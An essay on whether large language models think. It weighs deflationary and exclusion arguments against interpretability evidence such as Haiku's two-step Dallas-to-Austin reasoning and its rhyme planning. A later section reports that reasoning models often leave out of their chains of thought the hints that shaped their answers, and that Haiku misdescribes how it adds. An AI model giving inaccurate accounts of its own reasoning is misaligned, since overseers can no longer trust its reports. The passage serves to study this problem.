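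Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that when we ask a model for the capital of the Netherlands, we are really asking which word is likely to come next. In *Large Language Models* (2023), van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues replied that this overlooks what networks learn in order to predict well. For example, networks learn to represent how the phrases of a sentence fit together, though nobody trained them to.

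A more careful critic may claim that prediction *fully explains* everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever answer with a dilemma. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has admitted that the model understands. If it doesn't, she has assumed from the start that the model doesn't understand.

This answer is too quick, because the critic can start with something both sides accept, the words the model produces, and argue that she can explain them without mentioning understanding. This argument doesn't beg the question, but it leaves open whether her explanation is a reason to reject the one that mentions understanding.

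### When thought seems superfluous

*Deflating Deflationism* distinguishes two ways a model's origins or workings might undermine the evidence that it thinks. According to a *superfluity* argument, we don't need thought to explain what the model does. According to an *exclusion* argument, thought can't be the explanation, because the model lacks something thought requires.

Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for a superfluity argument. The debunking explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. It must also be the better explanation.

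Suppose a model completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" with the word "mortal". It has predicted the next token, but finding the right token here is a problem in logic, so the model may have predicted it by drawing the conclusion. Both explanations can be true. Nor does the fact that the model multiplies matrices show that it didn't reason, just as the firing of a student's neurons doesn't show that she didn't. A critic who thinks such explanations rule out reasoning in the model has to say why an explanation in terms of neurons doesn't rule it out in the student.

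Other explanations do compete. This is the most famous syllogism there is, so the model may simply have stored it. Or it may say "yes" whenever the words in the question are linked by the sentences before it. We can compare these explanations by asking what each predicts:

| Question | Next-token prediction | Stored answer | Linked words | Valid inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men are mortal. Socrates is a man. Is Socrates mortal? | Any answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
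| All wugs are green. Tiv is a wug. Is Tiv green? | Any answer | No prediction | Yes | Yes |
| All wugs are green. Tiv is green. Is Tiv a wug? | Any answer | No prediction | Yes | Can't tell |

If the model reliably gives the answers in the last column on many unfamiliar subjects, inference is the best of these explanations. If its answer to the last question is "yes", the critic has a good superfluity argument about these answers, and that argument doesn't depend on matrices.

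"It predicts the next token" is the simplest explanation in the table, but it fits every answer the model could give. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that simplicity should decide between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good, and this one doesn't help us predict what the model will do next.

They accept that a superfluity argument may work against a model's reports of conscious experience, which it could have copied from people's writing. The argument is much less convincing against correct answers about wugs, because the model can't have copied those.

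### When thought seems ruled out

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made a well-known exclusion argument in the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". They wrote that a language model's text isn't grounded in any intention to communicate or any model of the reader's mind, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They concluded that our impression that the text means something is an illusion, however well the model writes.

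Some arguments from a system's mechanism to its lack of thought are convincing. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across the sand and traces a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so it hasn't drawn him. But the resemblance in this case is a coincidence. If an ant drew recognisable portraits all day of whomever we named, we would need a different explanation, and we need one for a language model's sensible answers too, because they aren't a coincidence either.

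Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may learn to represent what people think and want because this helps it predict their words. It may also learn this when developers train it to give answers that people prefer. To show that it hasn't, the critic has to show that a network with billions of connections contains no such representations. She also has to show that thought requires a history of conversation, since a model might draw the conclusion about Tiv without having any idea what its reader believes.

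### The sceptic's best case

Definitions of reasoning usually mention thinking logically and systematically. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, the computer scientist Bertram Højer argues that researchers came to say that language models reason because the output looks like a series of logical steps, and that they did not show that a logical process produces it.

Højer describes a model as a Markov kernel, a rule that takes a text of limited length and gives a probability to every possible next token. If a model reasoned logically, changing a question in a way that preserves its logic should leave these probabilities almost the same. Højer measures the difference with the total variation distance:

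distance = ½ × Σ |P(token | version 1) − P(token | version 2)|

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and "no" 5% when we ask about Socrates, but 80% and 20% when we ask about Tiv. The distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, and for a perfectly consistent reasoner it would be 0. But training rewards a model for matching its data, not for keeping this distance small. Højer concludes that any consistency we find reflects regularities in the data and is not guaranteed.

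Højer is right that there is no guarantee, but human reasoning has none either. Students can learn logic from regularities in worked examples, so a system that learned from regularities may still have learned logic. And a Markov kernel specifies only which outputs follow which inputs. Block's lookup machine and a careful reasoner could have the same kernel, so we can't tell from a model's kernel which of them it resembles.

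Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, tries to avoid the redescription fallacy by arguing from properties that a transformer's design guarantees. He focuses on *format*, the way a representation is organised. A list puts its items in a single order, whereas a tree or network can relate them in several ways at once. Klein holds that human language requires formats richer than a list, and that a transformer's changing internal activity supports lists at best.

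Finding the structure of a sentence inside a model wouldn't refute Klein, who would want evidence that the model performs the right operations on that structure. A photograph of a network diagram contains the same information as the diagram, but a computer can't add a connection to the photograph and have everything else update correctly.

This is the right kind of argument, because it names a feature and offers a reason to think the design excludes it. But Klein limits it to very simple language models, takes his examples from the first version of GPT, and archived the paper as a draft he wasn't entirely happy with. He also explains that programmers can build networks out of simpler formats, so a critic has to show that training can't do the same. Even if he is right, it follows only that these models use language differently from us. Klein doesn't conclude that this makes their abilities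 trivial, and a critic who denies that they think has to add that thought requires the human format.

### Looking inside a model

Researchers often start by training a probe, a small program that reads a particular fact from a network's activity. Keller and Eisenmann describe one that used activity in the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. They conclude that a model sometimes gives a wrong answer even when it can detect that the answer is wrong.

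Finding information in a model with a probe doesn't by itself show that the model has a belief it doesn't express, because the network may never use that information. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, although the hand doesn't use this information. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore put more weight on interventions, such as the changes researchers made to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

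In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They built an approximate copy from 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, they traced which features affected which others, then tested those effects by changing the features in the original model.

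The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published some of the clearest cases. Their findings show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

### Two steps to Austin

Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and that these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". This is evidence that Haiku didn't just remember a similar sentence.

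When researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps.

This result supports the claim that the model thinks. The model had an internal state that concerned Texas, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned, and this state affected the answer much as a belief that Dallas is in Texas would. The answer also depended on Texas together with the request for a capital. This is harder to explain as one idea calling up another, which is how Gottlieb and colleagues could explain the step from Dallas to Texas. A critic can still doubt that the state was a judgement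 rather than just the activation of a concept.

### Planning a rhyme

There is evidence that a system that produces one token at a time can still plan ahead. Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Haiku a line of verse that ended in "grab it", and its next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words that led up to the rhyme. When the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

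Other researchers have had mixed results with other models:

- *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no evidence of planning when a Gemma model completed the same poem. Suppressing its "habit" features didn't change the words in between.
- *What's the plan?* (2026) could change the rhyme in every model it tested by altering activity at the last word of the first line. Altering activity at the line break also worked, but only in some models, including Gemma3 27B.
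- *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes and found a clear signal at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. There was no clear signal in models from these families with 8 billion parameters or fewer.
- Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, studied four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

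A model can also rhyme without choosing a word in advance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a mechanism in larger models that retrieves the sound of the first line's ending once the second line is well under way.

The experiments on Haiku refute the claim that producing one token at a time makes planning impossible. They also offer some support for the view that the model thinks, because a state about a later word guided what the model wrote before that word. But this state is more like an intention than a judgement, so the experiments leave open whether the model has beliefs. The negative results for smaller models don't count against their having thought, since people often start a sentence without knowing how it will end.

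### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two processes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens.

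Haiku's description of how it adds isn't reliable evidence of how it does. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learned to add separately. But this doesn't show that it wasn't thinking when it added. People recognise faces without being able to say how, and many have memorised the sums of single digits, as Haiku apparently has.

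The model also uses parts of this mechanism for other tasks. Its feature for "6 plus 9" was active when it predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is evidence that the model had not only stored answers to common sums. It leaves open whether the model has beliefs about numbers, because a pocket calculator can also use one method for many purposes.

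### What chains of thought leave out

A reasoning model's chain of thought looks like a record of its reasons. Researchers test whether it is by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model acknowledges the hint when the hint influences its answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether 12 reasoning models with public weights acknowledged hints in their chains of thought. The models acknowledged hints that appealed to an earlier answer only 35.5% of the time, compared with 53.9% for hints that appealed to an expert's opinion and close to 80% for hints that involved breaking rules. The highest and lowest rates among the models differed by 50 percentage points, so how much a chain of thought leaves out depends heavily on the model.

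These omissions are good evidence that we can't treat a chain of thought as a complete account of a model's reasons, but they don't show that the model had no reasons. An expert's opinion is often a good reason to choose an answer, so a model that relies on one without saying so may still be responding to evidence.

People also leave out influences on their choices when they explain them. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position.

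A chain of thought can help a model calculate even when it doesn't state the model's reasons. Højer cites an experiment in which even chains with invalid steps improved performance on some tasks. That counts against reading those steps as the argument that led to the answer.

### From mechanisms to thoughts

Cappelen and Dever object that research of this kind can't reveal mental states by itself. Suppose researchers find a part of a network that responds most strongly to a certain pattern of pixels, and they call it a dog-snout detector. The researchers see a snout in the pixels, but something has to make the detector represent a snout for the network. Cappelen and Dever also imagine that whenever you think of Aristotle, neurons in the shape of Argentina light up. The shape wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

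Interventions can show what features do, regardless of how researchers label them. Activating the California features made Haiku answer "Sacramento". But Cappelen and Dever are right that we need some theory to infer from this effect that the features represent California.

We may not need to know which theory of representation is correct to conclude that language models represent things. Goldstein and Levinstein consider several requirements that philosophers have proposed for representation, including that a state carries information about the world, that it affects behaviour, and that its structure matches what it represents. They argue that language models meet all of these requirements. They leave open whether the models also have beliefs and desires, partly because a small change to a prompt can make a model behave very differently.

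Cappelen and Dever also argue that a model could reason even if researchers found no reasoning inside it. A person might speak using rough shortcuts and still follow the rules of grammar, because she, or the people around her, used those rules to correct the shortcuts. This is a good reason not to treat one failed search as proof that the model doesn't reason. But anyone who says that the reasoning happens somewhere else should say where, and how we could find it.

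In 2025 David Chalmers proposed propositional interpretability, a research programme that would connect mechanisms to thoughts more directly. Its aim is to describe a system in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing *that* Dallas is in Texas. He challenged researchers to build a tool for "thought logging", which would record all the relevant attitudes a system has over time.

Current methods are far from this. An active feature for Texas is more like a word than a sentence, so we can't tell from it whether the model judges that Dallas is in Texas, merely supposes it, or is keeping the concept available. The "rabbit" features are similarly unclear, because the model might intend to write "rabbit" or only expect the word to come up.

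Chalmers's programme still needs a theory, and he draws on philosophical accounts of what gives a state its content. A thought log that recorded no beliefs in a language model could also support a denial only if we had evidence that the logging tool could detect beliefs in a system that had them.

### Findings that would support a denial

The study of Dallas could have found that suppressing the Texas features made no difference, and that the model still answered "Austin" after a user asked it to imagine that Dallas was in Oklahoma. A stored link from Dallas to Austin would then have explained the correct answer and predicted the mistake. That would have been a good reason to deny that the model had worked out the correct answer.

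Researchers have found shortcuts like this in smaller networks. The network that learned modular addition relied at first on memorised answers, and Wu and colleagues' network initially chose digits from the first two lines of a program. Both shortcuts explained what the networks got right and predicted what they would get wrong.

Larger models have weaknesses that could have a similar explanation. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails when the question is reversed. We expect someone who knows that a certain woman is an actor's mother to be able to name her son. A model that can't may have stored a one-way link between names rather than a belief about a family. But people also recall some things more easily in one direction, so researchers would have to show that the link explains the model's correct answers as well as its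 mistakes.

The critic could do this by removing the link to see whether the correct answers disappear, and by writing new questions for which the link gives the wrong answer. If the model made exactly the predicted mistakes, and no other process could produce the right answer, the critic would have a better explanation of the model's answers than thought.

Finding a shortcut would explain only the answers that depend on it. Haiku used both a shortcut and an intermediate step for the same question, so finding one doesn't rule out the other. To deny on this basis that a whole model thinks, researchers would have to find shortcuts that explain its successes on many kinds of new problems, including the hardest ones it can solve. They can't do this with a method that gives insight into only a quarter of the prompts.
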